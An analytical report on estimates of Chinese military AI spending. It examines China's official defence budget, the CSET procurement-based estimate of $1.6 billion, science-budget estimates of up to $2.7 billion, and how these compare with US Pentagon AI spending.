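# Estimates of Chinese Military AI Spending and the Special Zone's Share

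## What military AI spending includes and what China publishes

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is putting artificial intelligence into drones, other uncrewed systems and the networks that direct them. The amount it spends on this is not public. The Chinese government announces a total for national defence each year, but the few breakdowns of that total have no entry for AI, so analysts outside China have had to estimate the amount. Some worked from procurement notices, and the best known of these estimates, published in 2021, depends on a share of 1.9 percent. Others started from sums in the state's science spending that no published account explains. Interpreting any of these estimates requires knowing what the official defence budget covers and what should count as AI spending.

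### The official budget

On 5 March 2026 China's Ministry of Finance, in its *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), asked the national legislature for 1.909561 trillion yuan for defence, 7 percent more than the 1.784665 trillion it had spent the year before. The request is one line, between diplomacy and public security. In a short passage elsewhere, the ministry promises support for "advanced combat capabilities" and for the resettlement of former soldiers. The report mentions AI under industrial policy rather than defence, naming embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) as an industry the ministry wants to foster.

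The 2026 budget of 1.91 trillion yuan is about $277 billion. Zhao (2026), in *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%*, noted that the percentage rise was the smallest since 2021. Another published figure, 1.94 trillion yuan, is the defence total for the whole national budget, including local governments, while 1.91 trillion is the central government's part. Both figures come from Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for the military's delegation to the legislature, whose remarks of 10 March appear in CCTV+'s *China sets defense spending in 2026 general public budget* (2026). Zhang also said that the government's practice is to "publicize the total figure of defense expenditure", which does not commit it to publishing more.

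China has occasionally published more, however. Most of the defence white papers it has issued since 1995 divide the budget into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. The most recent, from July 2019, covers 2010 to 2017, and equipment took about 41 percent in 2017. China also reports figures to the United Nations in some years, so the 2017 split is not the last official one, though writers often treat it as such. ChinaPower's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a feature that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington updated in September 2026, lists UN returns for eight fiscal years, the latest being 2024. Equipment reached 42.4 percent that year, the highest share on record. In the mid-2000s, each of the three categories took roughly a third.

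Equipment spending, the part of China's official budget assigned to weapons and equipment, is the obvious base for estimating what the PLA pays for AI systems. Applying the 42.4 percent equipment share to the 2024 budget of 1.67 trillion yuan gives about 710 billion yuan, or some $100 billion. If the share has held since then, the 2026 figure is near 810 billion yuan. The published figure does not break equipment spending down into categories such as ships and software.

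Fuller reporting to the UN would not show how much China spends on military AI either. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) reproduces the returns of 62 governments, and China was not yet among them when the UN compiled it in July 2025. The UN's most detailed form has separate rows for aircraft, missiles, ships, armoured vehicles, artillery, ammunition and electronics, and two rows for research and development, but none for AI or software. Governments also need not fill in every row. Australia entered all 14.1 billion Australian dollars of its 2024 procurement under "Other".

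### The March 2026 statement on intelligentization

In the same remarks of 10 March, Zhang Xiaogang named four uses for the increase in the defence budget. The first was the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization". The PLA uses "mechanization" to mean equipping itself with modern vehicles and weapons, "informatization" to mean adding sensors and networks, and "intelligentization" to mean modernisation built on AI and autonomous systems.

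In the *Global Times* report *国防支出首提“智能化”* (roughly, "Defence spending mentions 'intelligentization' for the first time"), Guo (2026) wrote that no earlier explanation of the defence budget had included the word. Zhang Junshe, a military commentator, told Guo that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just begun intelligentization.

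Zhang Xiaogang gave no amount for AI. The whole increase over 2025 is about 125 billion yuan, or $18 billion, and AI gets an unknown fraction of it, because the other listed uses include logistics, weapons development, training, military academies and political conduct. The increase is not a ceiling on new AI money, since the PLA can also move money to AI from the 1.78 trillion yuan it already had. Guo points out that the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan contained nearly the same phrase in October 2025, so the spokesman may have been following them rather than describing the accounts. The statement is decent evidence that AI is now an official priority for the defence budget, but it can't be converted into an amount.

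### What the budget leaves out

The official total is also incomplete. According to ChinaPower, the omissions include some military research and development, parts of the space programme, funds for defence mobilisation, recruitment bonuses for college students and the running costs of provincial bases. The People's Armed Police has a separate budget, 178.8 billion yuan at the central level in 2025, although it answers to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party and state body that commands the PLA. But the defence budget also includes disaster relief and the offices and assistants of retired senior officers, costs that many countries book elsewhere.

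The omission that matters most for AI is military R&D. Cheung (2019) wrote in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, a study of China's defence industry, that the money for it comes primarily from other parts of the central government's budget, above all from allocations to the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which oversees the defence industry. ChinaPower makes the weaker claim that "some" military R&D falls outside the defence budget. Cheung was describing the system of the mid-2010s, and neither source gives a figure for the missing spending. The Finance Ministry's report lists central government science spending separately, at 426.42 billion yuan for 2026, up 10 percent, but doesn't show how much of it pays for military work.

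Estimates of China's total military spending try to include what the official budget omits. The official budget for 2025 was worth about $246.5 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimated total spending that year at $336 billion, or 1.7 percent of China's economic output. ChinaPower reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London estimated it at $341 billion. The two estimates are close, but they may well rely on the same scarce evidence.

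In December 2024, the Pentagon estimated that China was spending 40 to 90 percent more on its military than it announced, according to *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B* (Bertuca, 2024). A year later, it had lowered the margin to between 32 and 63 percent, according to ChinaPower. In 2002, it had thought the true figure might be as much as four times the official one.

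Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham's 2024 study, which ChinaPower also summarises, gives a higher estimate of $471 billion for 2024. They converted yuan into dollars by purchasing power to account for lower costs in China, such as soldiers' pay and steel for ships. The result is about 1.4 times what market exchange rates would give. The $135 billion difference comes from the conversion method and does not represent additional spending.

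On 4 December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, that PLA procurement totalled $158 billion in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's. The official equipment share for that year, as worked out above, is near $100 billion. If AI spending is estimated as a fixed percentage of equipment spending, using the consultancy's figure instead of the official one raises the result by more than half.

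### Where AI money could sit

Equipment purchases are the easiest part of military AI spending to see. When the PLA buys a drone, a server or a licence for image-analysis software, it sometimes publishes an award notice that names the winning supplier and, in some cases, states the contract's value.

Defence R&D is harder to follow because more than one body pays for it. SASTIND is a state agency, but the military also has its own research sponsors. The CMC Science and Technology Commission promotes defence science and emerging technology. According to Cheung, reforms that began in late 2015 moved it out of the PLA's old armaments department and made it report directly to the CMC. The National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone (国防科技创新特区, here the Special Zone) is a programme that funds military research, not a geographical area.

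Classified programmes can fall under either heading and are unlikely to leave public notices. China discloses even less about this spending than Russia does. Russia's budget has a category for classified spending, which according to SIPRI grew from an estimated 73 percent of the national defence budget in 2024 to around 79 percent in 2025. Outsiders can therefore see the size of Russia's classified spending, though not what it buys. China publishes a single defence line that does not separate out classified spending, so there is no sound way to estimate the value of hidden contracts from the visible ones.

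The state-owned defence firms also have their own money. Ten large groups dominated the industry when Cheung surveyed it, with combined profits of 120 billion yuan in 2015. About half of the industry's revenue and profit came from civilian business, and the share could reach 80 to 90 percent in ordnance and nuclear work. Since 2013 the firms have also been able to raise funds from shareholders, banks and bond buyers. A group that develops a navigation or targeting system with these funds spends nothing from the defence budget until the PLA buys the product.

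The PLA also benefits from civilian research it didn't pay for. For example, a weapons maker may adapt an image-recognition model that a university trained with an ordinary science grant or that a company built for traffic cameras. Counting the original cost of such research would make the estimate of military AI spending very large and nearly meaningless, since most advances in general-purpose AI could then qualify, but excluding it makes China's effort look smaller than the capability it produces.

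### One drone, several totals

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of definition alone can change an estimate of military AI spending. Suppose the PLA orders 100 reconnaissance drones with target-recognition software, at 1 million yuan each. Of each drone's price, 40,000 yuan is for the software, 60,000 yuan is for the processor that runs it, and the rest is for the airframe, engine, camera and radio. SASTIND had earlier paid 30 million yuan to develop the software.

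| What counts as AI spending | Total (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| The recognition software | 4 |
| The software and its processors | 10 |
| The software, its processors and the earlier development | 40 |
| The complete drones | 100 |
| The complete drones and the earlier development | 130 |

The highest total is more than thirty times the lowest, and there is a case for each. The PLA would probably have bought reconnaissance drones anyway, which supports counting only the software. But the drone cannot pick out targets by itself without that software, and the contract may show only a single price for the finished aircraft, in which case an analyst would have to count the full price. Adding the 30 million yuan of development money to the 100 million would count it twice if the manufacturer paid it from its own funds and recovered it through the price of the drones. If SASTIND paid it three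 years before the order, it belongs to a different year's spending.

AI's share of contracts can also differ from its share of spending. Suppose the same order is the only AI contract among 50 that the PLA awards in some period, worth 10 billion yuan altogether. AI's count share, the percentage of contracts, is then 2 percent. Its value share, the percentage of money, is 1 percent if the complete drones count as AI spending and 0.04 percent if only the software does. An analyst who didn't know the individual prices and multiplied the count share by the total would report 200 million yuan of AI spending, which is twice the price of the drones and fifty times the price of the software.

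## The 2021 estimate from procurement records

The best known figure for Chinese military AI spending is "more than $1.6 billion" a year. It comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), published in October 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy calculated the share of published contracts, by number, that were for AI and applied it to the PLA's estimated equipment spending.

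### From 66,207 records to $1.6 billion

The 2021 estimate comes from a set of 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence firms published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Many of the records came from earlier steps in a purchase, such as requests for prices and invitations to bid, but 21,086 were award notices. Of these, 18,354 were public and gave details such as the buyer and the winning supplier. The rest were marked confidential or secret. A table in the study implies 18,573 public award notices instead, which would lower AI's share by only about 0.02 of a percentage point. The public contracts ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished combat drones.

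Next, the authors searched the names of the public contracts for 14 keywords, including the Chinese for "algorithm", "autonomous", "unmanned", "robot", "prediction" and "learning". The search found 523 contracts, many of which had little to do with AI. "Learning" matched military education as well as machine learning, for instance, and "automatic" matched factory tools. The authors went through the 523 by hand and removed 180, leaving 343, or 1.9 percent of the 18,354.

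To convert that share into dollars, they needed a figure for equipment spending. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and they assumed that equipment still took about 41 percent of it, as in 2017. That gave about $86 billion, 1.9 percent of which is $1.6 billion.

The calculation combines contracts from 2020, a budget from 2021 and an equipment share from 2017, but the mismatch in years makes little difference. Using the 42.4 percent equipment share that China later reported for 2024 would raise the result by about 3 percent. The result depends far more on whether the share of contracts is a good estimate of the share of spending.

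### The money in the notices

Only 205 of the 343 AI contracts stated a value. The cheapest was an "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm system for 9,000 yuan ($1,300), and the most expensive was a platform for managing drone data, at 21 million yuan ($3 million). The 205 contracts averaged about 1.7 million yuan ($240,000) and totaled $49 million.

Endnote 41 of the study gives the same total as "3.5 billion RMB", which appears to be ten times too large. At the exchange rate the authors used, $49 million is about 350 million yuan, and 205 contracts at 1.7 million yuan each also come to about 350 million. The error doesn't affect the $1.6 billion figure, because the authors didn't use the contract values to calculate it.

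The contract values do allow a rough check of the $1.6 billion estimate, however. If the 138 contracts without a stated value cost the same on average as the others, all 343 were worth about $82 million. They cover eight months, so a full year would come to roughly $120 million. Fedasiuk and colleagues did not publish that figure, which is a new calculation from their data. It is crude because buyers may be more inclined to withhold the value of a large contract and may not spend evenly through the year. Still, $120 million is only about a thirteenth of the estimate, so more than 90 percent of the estimate is extrapolation beyond the contracts they found.

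### Is $1.6 billion a floor?

CSET calls its estimate a "floor" for Chinese military AI spending, meaning that the true amount is probably higher. For the calculation to give a floor, AI contracts must cost at least as much as the PLA's average purchase. The full formula has three terms:

AI spending = equipment spending × AI's count share × (average price of an AI contract ÷ average price of all contracts)

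The 2021 estimate uses only the first two terms, which is the same as setting the price ratio to 1. If AI contracts cost a tenth as much as the average purchase, the estimate falls to $160 million.

Little is known about the true ratio. The study's pricing section gives no average for the roughly 18,000 contracts unrelated to AI. Those contracts cover items such as toilet seats and ball bearings, so AI contracts may well be more expensive than the average public contract. CSET has put its raw award data online, so other researchers could test this.

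But the $86 billion also pays for warships, fighters and missiles. At the 2020 rate, there would be about 27,500 public award notices a year. If they accounted for all $86 billion, the average contract would have to cost $3.1 million, slightly more than the most expensive AI contract in the sample. They almost certainly account for much less, because Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's largest programmes are classified or otherwise missing from the data. The estimate therefore applies a percentage from small purchases to a budget that probably goes mostly to large ones. It is too high unless AI makes up a similar share of spending in the large programmes, and the notices contain no evidence about that.

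#### The buyers

The PLA's five service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. Most of the others came from state-owned defence firms and their subsidiaries, with some from theatre commands, military academies and research institutes.

The equipment budget covers what the PLA buys, while a defence firm's contracts are often for parts and factory supplies. When an aircraft maker buys a sensor for a drone, the PLA pays for that sensor later, as part of the drone's price. The service branches' own contracts are therefore arguably a better match for the budget. Of those contracts, 188, or 5 percent, were for AI, and applying that share to $86 billion gives $4.3 billion.

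Among the other buyers, the AI share was only 1.1 percent. The overall figure of 1.9 percent combines the two groups, so it depends on how many notices from each the collection happened to include. If it had included half as many from the other buyers, with the same AI share among them, the overall share would have been 2.4 percent and the estimate about $2.1 billion, even if the PLA had bought the same things.

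The 5 percent share is based on a sample with few contracts from the services that operate China's fighters and land-based missiles. The Air Force accounts for 199 contracts and the Rocket Force for 69, of which four were related to AI, so the sample is unlikely to represent either service's spending.

#### The definition of AI

The 2021 estimate used a broad definition of AI-related equipment that included most contracts describing "intelligent" equipment. It counted off-the-shelf drones, intelligent weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution, but excluded drone wing parts, "intelligent welding systems" and automatic drilling equipment.

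Intelligent and autonomous vehicles, most of them aircraft, made up 121 of the 343 contracts. The authors acknowledge that they could not easily tell autonomous aircraft from remotely piloted ones. Excluding all 121 contracts lowers AI's share to 1.2 percent and the estimate to about $1.0 billion, but this is too strict, since some of the vehicles surely did use AI. But the keyword search would have missed radars or missile components that relied on AI but had ordinary names.

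Such counts depend on the search method. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on a commercial dataset of more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020. The company searched for two Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligent" and flagged 1,617 tenders, about 0.2 percent of the collection and roughly a tenth of CSET's share. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because CSET used 14 keywords and counted only award notices.

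The table shows how the estimate changes with the count share and the price ratio. The $1.6 billion figure comes from *Harnessed Lightning*, and the other amounts are new calculations from its data.

| AI's count share | If AI contracts cost the average | If they cost a tenth of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percent (all buyers, vehicles left out) | $1.0 billion | $100 million |
| 1.9 percent (all buyers) | $1.6 billion | $160 million |
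| 5 percent (service branches only) | $4.3 billion | $430 million |

#### Why the authors expected a higher figure

Fedasiuk and colleagues said their estimate depended on public contracts reflecting the PLA's priorities. They thought actual spending was higher because the most expensive AI projects were probably classified, and because AI was still an emerging technology, so more of the money would go to research and development than to finished products. They also cited an earlier CSET ceiling of $2.7 billion for defence-related AI research, and concluded that annual spending was in the low billions of dollars.

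The point about research is a good one, since a percentage of equipment spending will not capture R&D paid for outside the defence budget.

Classified projects are a weaker reason to raise the estimate, because the $86 billion is meant to cover all the equipment in the official budget, including secret purchases. Taking 1.9 percent of the whole amount already assumes that AI gets 1.9 percent of the secret part. Secret programmes would raise the estimate only if AI's share of their cost is higher than that. The share may be higher, particularly if the PLA keeps its most advanced drones and targeting systems out of public notices, but the public contracts are not enough to determine this.

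If a floor is the amount that the evidence shows was spent, it is the $49 million in contracts with stated values, and even that depends on the broad definition of AI. The $1.6 billion is better read as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

### CSET's later procurement studies

CSET has since published two studies of PLA procurement in 2023 and 2024. Both have larger AI samples than the 2021 study, but neither estimates how much the PLA spends on AI.

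McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related award notices. They used a much longer list of keywords than the 2021 study and also used an OpenAI language model to classify each notice. When the keywords and the model gave different results, a person decided. Their definition was also broad, covering data collection and any hardware that might run AI, though it excluded medical systems. In most cases the buyer was the PLA itself rather than a defence firm.

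Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 included a value, for a total of $535.5 million. The average was about $256,000, close to the 2020 average of $240,000, so the publicly visible contracts were still small.

Scaling this total in the same way as the 2020 figure gives about $370 million a year if the notices cover the full 24 months. The data are missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, and if they effectively cover only 20 months, the result is closer to $440 million. Both figures are again new calculations, and either is three or four times the $120 million for 2020. The difference can't be taken as growth, because the two studies used different definitions and a different mix of buyers.

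McFaul and colleagues provide a fairer comparison over time within their own data. They found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent (they give it as 16 percent). The value of the notices rose more slowly, by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

The study also shows that a group's share of contracts can differ greatly from its share of contract value. Among suppliers that won at least two contracts, companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms did. But their contracts were worth $100.8 million in total, compared with $242.9 million for the state-owned firms, whose average contract was more than four times as large.

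McFaul and colleagues do not extrapolate from the $535.5 million to the whole military, and they caution that public notices may not represent everything the PLA buys. They also don't say how many award notices of all kinds the PLA published in those two years, so nobody can use their study to update the 1.9 percent.

The second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), looks at what the PLA asked for rather than what it bought. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, which are notices inviting companies to offer a product or service, and concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The requests included systems to help commanders make decisions, to detect ships and submarines, and to create and detect deepfakes.

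Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues think many were for prototypes or trial purchases. They found no requests for major weapons systems, which fits the view that the PLA buys these through other channels.

Even if the authors had added up the budgets in the requests, the total would be a poor estimate of spending. A request doesn't show that the PLA signed a contract or that the product worked. The sample also mixes early statements of intent, requests for prices and formal tenders, so a single purchase could appear more than once.

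### Access to the notices

All of these studies depend on the PLA publishing notices that foreigners can read. Access has become harder since 2020 but has not ended.

In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had restricted or cut off overseas access to several kinds of database. These included procurement documents, company registrations, patents and academic journals, according to a summary by investingLive. The newspaper also reported that American think-tank studies had helped prompt the restrictions, and named CSET among the think tanks, according to CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*. CSET researchers wrote in *Time* that press coverage had linked some of the lost data to reports on the PLA's efforts to obtain American-designed chips.

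Government websites have also become hard to reach from abroad. In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested all 13,508 official Chinese government sites through connections in 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible. Only about 10 percent of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors, and most of the other failures came from poor network connections. The test did not focus on the PLA's procurement sites, so it is only indirect evidence about military notices.

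Probasco and colleagues give more direct evidence. They write that the requests they studied are "no longer accessible online", and they do not cite individual requests for that reason and because the documents are sensitive. They don't say whether the PLA removed the requests to keep foreigners from reading them or because the purchases were over. Either way, other researchers cannot check the results against the original pages.

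But CSET has continued to obtain new notices. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. One, from July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia H20 chips.

The PLA has a practical reason to keep publishing procurement requests, since private companies can't bid for work they don't know about. International Business Times reported at the time, in *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*, that the PLA set up its weapons procurement website partly to help such companies enter the defence market. Probasco and colleagues think the recent requests are so detailed because the PLA wants to attract commercial suppliers.

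Partial access is a particular problem for the 2021 method, which needs all award notices, not just those about AI. If the PLA withholds its most sensitive contracts first, and AI contracts are more likely to be among them, AI's measured share will fall even if the PLA is buying more AI.

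## Estimates from research budgets and the comparison with the United States

Award notices show little of the PLA's research spending, which may make up most of what it spends on a new technology. Two years before *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019) used published science budgets to estimate what the Chinese government, including its armed forces, spent on AI research in 2018.

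Acharya and Arnold wanted to test some very high figures then in circulation. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that Chinese spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and commentators often took this to mean government research money. Acharya and Arnold concluded that the government had probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and almost certainly not tens of billions. The military portion, with an upper limit of $2.7 billion, was the least certain part of their estimate.

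### From unexplained science spending to $2.7 billion

China's Ministry of Finance reported 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) of central and local government science spending for 2018. The line items add up to 523.9 billion, which leaves 308.8 billion with no stated purpose. To get an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of this remainder was military spending. They counted 60 percent of it as R&D, about 185 billion yuan ($27 billion), and assumed that between 1 and 10 percent of the R&D went to AI. That gives roughly 1.8 billion to 19 billion yuan, or $300 million to $2.7 billion.

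The practice of treating unexplained science spending as military comes from *Demystifying central government R&D spending in China* (Sun and Cao, 2014). According to Acharya and Arnold, Sun and Cao attributed 105.9 billion yuan of undisclosed central spending in 2011 to defence agencies and estimated that 57.5 percent of it was R&D. Acharya and Arnold rounded this to 60 percent. The ratio was seven years old by 2018, but using 50 or 70 percent instead would change the result by only a sixth.

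The assumption that all the unexplained money was military matters far more, and Acharya and Arnold themselves call it "highly unlikely". Sun and Cao looked only at central government spending, whereas most of the 308.8 billion yuan is local. An endnote in the CSET paper gives the split as 88 billion central and 300 billion local, but these add up to 388 billion, so the local figure should presumably be about 221 billion. Acharya and Arnold included the local money because the central remainder was smaller than in 2011, and they doubted that defence science spending had shrunk. That justifies counting some of the local money, but hardly all of it. If only the central 88 billion is military, defence R&D comes to about 53 billion yuan and the upper limit for AI falls to about $770 million.

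Even the unexplained part of central government R&D funding may include civilian money. Instrument Business Outlook, in a summary of Chinese research spending up to 2011, reported that 45 percent of central government R&D funding and over 70 percent of its basic-research funding was unaccounted for and assumed to be defence-related. The military is unlikely to have paid for most of the central government's basic research.

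Acharya and Arnold also checked their R&D total by projecting Sun and Cao's 2011 figure for defence R&D forward to 2018. If it had grown by 12.7 percent a year, as fast as China's public R&D in general, it would have reached about 140 billion yuan ($20.5 billion). This is about a quarter below their upper limit of 185 billion yuan, which suggests that the limit is not absurd. But the check is not independent evidence, because it starts from the same assumption about undisclosed money.

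### The borrowed AI share

Acharya and Arnold had no data on how the PLA divides its research money among technologies, so they used the AI share from two civilian programmes. Their reason was that they had no evidence that the military's share was much larger or smaller than that of civilian agencies.

The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research. A keyword search of its 2018 grants found that 3.1 percent of the money went to AI. By the foundation's own categories, the share was 1.2 percent for AI alone, or 3.2 percent with automation included.

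For applied work, Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs, which invite proposals for specific technologies. Of the 594 sub-projects in the calls they reviewed, 22 met a strict definition of AI and 85 met a broad one that included robotics and "smart" systems. The calls did not give a budget for each sub-project, so they divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. This put AI's share at 3 percent under the strict definition and 13 percent under the broad one. They lowered the top figure to 10 percent because many of the robotics and infrastructure projects probably spent heavily on hardware and little on AI.

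The reviewed calls were worth 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4 percent of the civilian applied research and development they were used to represent. The 10 percent used to calculate the $2.7 billion figure therefore comes from a small civilian sample.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, cast doubt on this step in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, February 2020). They pointed out that the two programmes account for only about 10 percent of the $60 billion that China's central and local governments spent on non-defence R&D in 2018, and thought it unlikely that anyone could analyse the other 90 percent in similar detail. Both studies had also chosen programmes known to fund AI, so the rest of China's research might well have a lower AI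 share.

Colvin and colleagues left out defence, but their objection is even stronger there. The CSET estimate takes a percentage from a tenth of civilian research and applies it to the rest, and then to military research, though the sample contains no military projects. The PLA's share could be well above the civilian share, given its stated interest in AI, or below it if most of its research money goes to missiles, aircraft and ships.

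The estimates also depend on how AI is defined. Colvin and colleagues used the US government's budget category for AI, which excludes projects that mainly belong under another heading, such as robotics. They found AI shares of 1.0 percent in the science foundation and 0.7 percent in the key programmes. Their definition is probably too narrow for a full count. In its own non-defence research for 2020, the US government found $654 million of spending in this category and another $319 million of AI work under other headings. Still, 1 percent of Acharya and Arnold's defence R&D total would be only about $270 million.

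Acharya and Arnold warned that they had calculated the component figures only as inputs to an order-of-magnitude estimate and that the figures "should not be cited on their own". They gave the military component "very low certainty". Two years later, CSET's procurement study cited the military figure on its own as a ceiling. The figure is a ceiling only if the 10 percent limit holds, and only for research funded from the government's science budget.

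### The same percentages applied to 2026

In March 2026, a South China Morning Post article, which The Star ran as *How China is beating the US in new weapons race*, gave a newer range for all Chinese military research. According to the article, "most external estimates" put research at 5 to 10 percent of China's defence spending, or about $20 billion to $50 billion a year, but it names none of them.

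Those dollar amounts imply total military spending of $400 billion to $500 billion. That total is well above the official 2026 budget of $277 billion and also exceeds the estimates of about $340 billion for 2025 that ChinaPower lists. Five to 10 percent of $340 billion would be $17 billion to $34 billion.

The table applies the 1 to 10 percent AI share to each estimate of defence R&D. Apart from the $2.7 billion, the AI amounts are new calculations. They show how much the method's results depend on its inputs and are not estimates of what the PLA spends.

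| Defence R&D | AI at 1 percent | AI at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 53 billion yuan (2018, central money only) | $77 million | $770 million |
| 140 billion yuan (2018, projected from 2011) | $200 million | $2.0 billion |
| 185 billion yuan (2018, all unexplained money) | $270 million | $2.7 billion |
| $20 billion to $50 billion (2026 press range) | $200 million to $500 million | $2 billion to $5 billion |

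Estimates from research budgets put Chinese military AI spending in 2026 between $200 million and $5 billion, a 25-fold range. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the share of military research spending that goes to AI, so a better figure for total military research spending would not narrow it much.

### Why $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion are not one range

In 2021, Fedasiuk and colleagues used the two CSET figures together, writing that the PLA's AI spending was probably on par with the US military's if it was between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year. News reports omitted that condition. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* gave the range as CSET's estimate of annual spending, and Naval Technology's *The role of AI in the People's Liberation Army* described it as spending on "AI research and procurement".

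But the two figures don't form a range, because they measure different things. The $1.6 billion is for equipment and is based on contracts from 2020, while the $2.7 billion is the most that the 2018 science budget might have provided for military AI research. If both figures were right, it would make sense to add them, because the PLA both develops AI and buys it.

Adding the $1.6 billion to the research estimate of $300 million to $2.7 billion gives a total of $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion. This total is no more reliable than the figures it combines. Those figures come from different years, and adding them would count some money twice if the equipment budget pays for part of the research.

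### The claim of parity with the US military

For U.S. spending, Fedasiuk and colleagues relied on earlier analyses of Pentagon research and procurement budgets. These estimated 2020 spending at $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Their count for China included both categories, since its keywords covered autonomy and more than a third of the contracts it found were for vehicles.

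The comparable American figure is therefore $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The PLA's range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion barely overlaps with it, so the United States probably spent more. The PLA looks like the bigger spender when its range, which includes drones, is compared with American spending on AI alone, but only because of that difference in coverage.

The Chinese and American estimates are closer to equal when both exclude vehicles. The Chinese procurement estimate then falls to about $1.0 billion, as calculated earlier, which is within the American AI range. But the American figure also includes research, which the Chinese estimate leaves out.

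American spending is also hard to estimate, even with published budgets. Acharya and Arnold cite a Bloomberg Government count of $4 billion in planned Pentagon spending on AI and machine-learning research for fiscal 2020. That is at least three times the AI figure that the 2021 comparison used for the same year.

#### Purchasing power

The comparison converts yuan into dollars at market exchange rates, which understates what the PLA can buy, especially when it pays for programmers or engineers.

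Fedasiuk and colleagues mention the problem in an endnote, but they write that the yuan's purchasing power is "more than four times" that of the dollar. They seem to have misread a purchasing-power conversion rate of about four yuan per dollar. With the market rate near 6.9, that conversion rate would mean a given sum buys about 1.7 times as much in China as in the United States.

Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham estimated a factor of about 1.4 for military spending as a whole. Applying it would raise the range from $1.6–2.7 billion to $2.2–3.8 billion, much closer to the American total. But no single factor suits AI, because Chinese software developers are cheaper than American ones, while an imported Nvidia processor costs the PLA at least as much as it costs the Pentagon, and possibly more if the PLA has to buy it through a reseller to avoid export controls.

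Price changes since 2021 also make the old conversion less useful. The Washington-based Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) noted that deflation in China was increasing how much the PLA could buy with its budget.

### US spending in 2026

American spending plans have grown enormously since the 2021 comparison. But most of the large figures in the news are requests to Congress or contract maximums, and much less money has been committed.

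| Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Pentagon request for autonomy and autonomous systems |
| More than $54 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Pentagon request for its autonomous warfare group |
| $91.8 billion | September 2023 to March 2026 | Maximum value of federal AI contracts |
| $7.2 billion | September 2023 to March 2026 | Money committed under those contracts |

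*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports the $13.4 billion request. The request covers uncrewed and remotely operated drones and weapons, so much of it would pay for things other than AI. It also leaves out AI used in areas such as surveillance, maintenance forecasting and office work.

The request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is four times as large. TechRepublic's *New Pentagon Plan Would Pour $54B Into Drones, AI Combat Systems* (2026) reported that the money would go to a new unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and was more than a hundred times what similar programmes had received before. This money, too, would buy complete drones as well as the software that controls them.

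Congress may not provide all of it. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In June, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would consider cutting conventional weapons to protect its drone money if the reconciliation bill failed, and *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators doubted it would pass. The regular defence bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) was still a draft on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

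*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives a figure closer to actual spending. It covers 1,743 federal contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. The government had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion under them. Defense Department contracts made up 98.9 percent of the total potential value, and presumably most of the obligations.

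The $91.8 billion is the maximum value of the contracts, and the government often spends less than the maximum. Toh and Ayoub recount that in 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The contract did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army has since reassigned it to the defence company Anduril.

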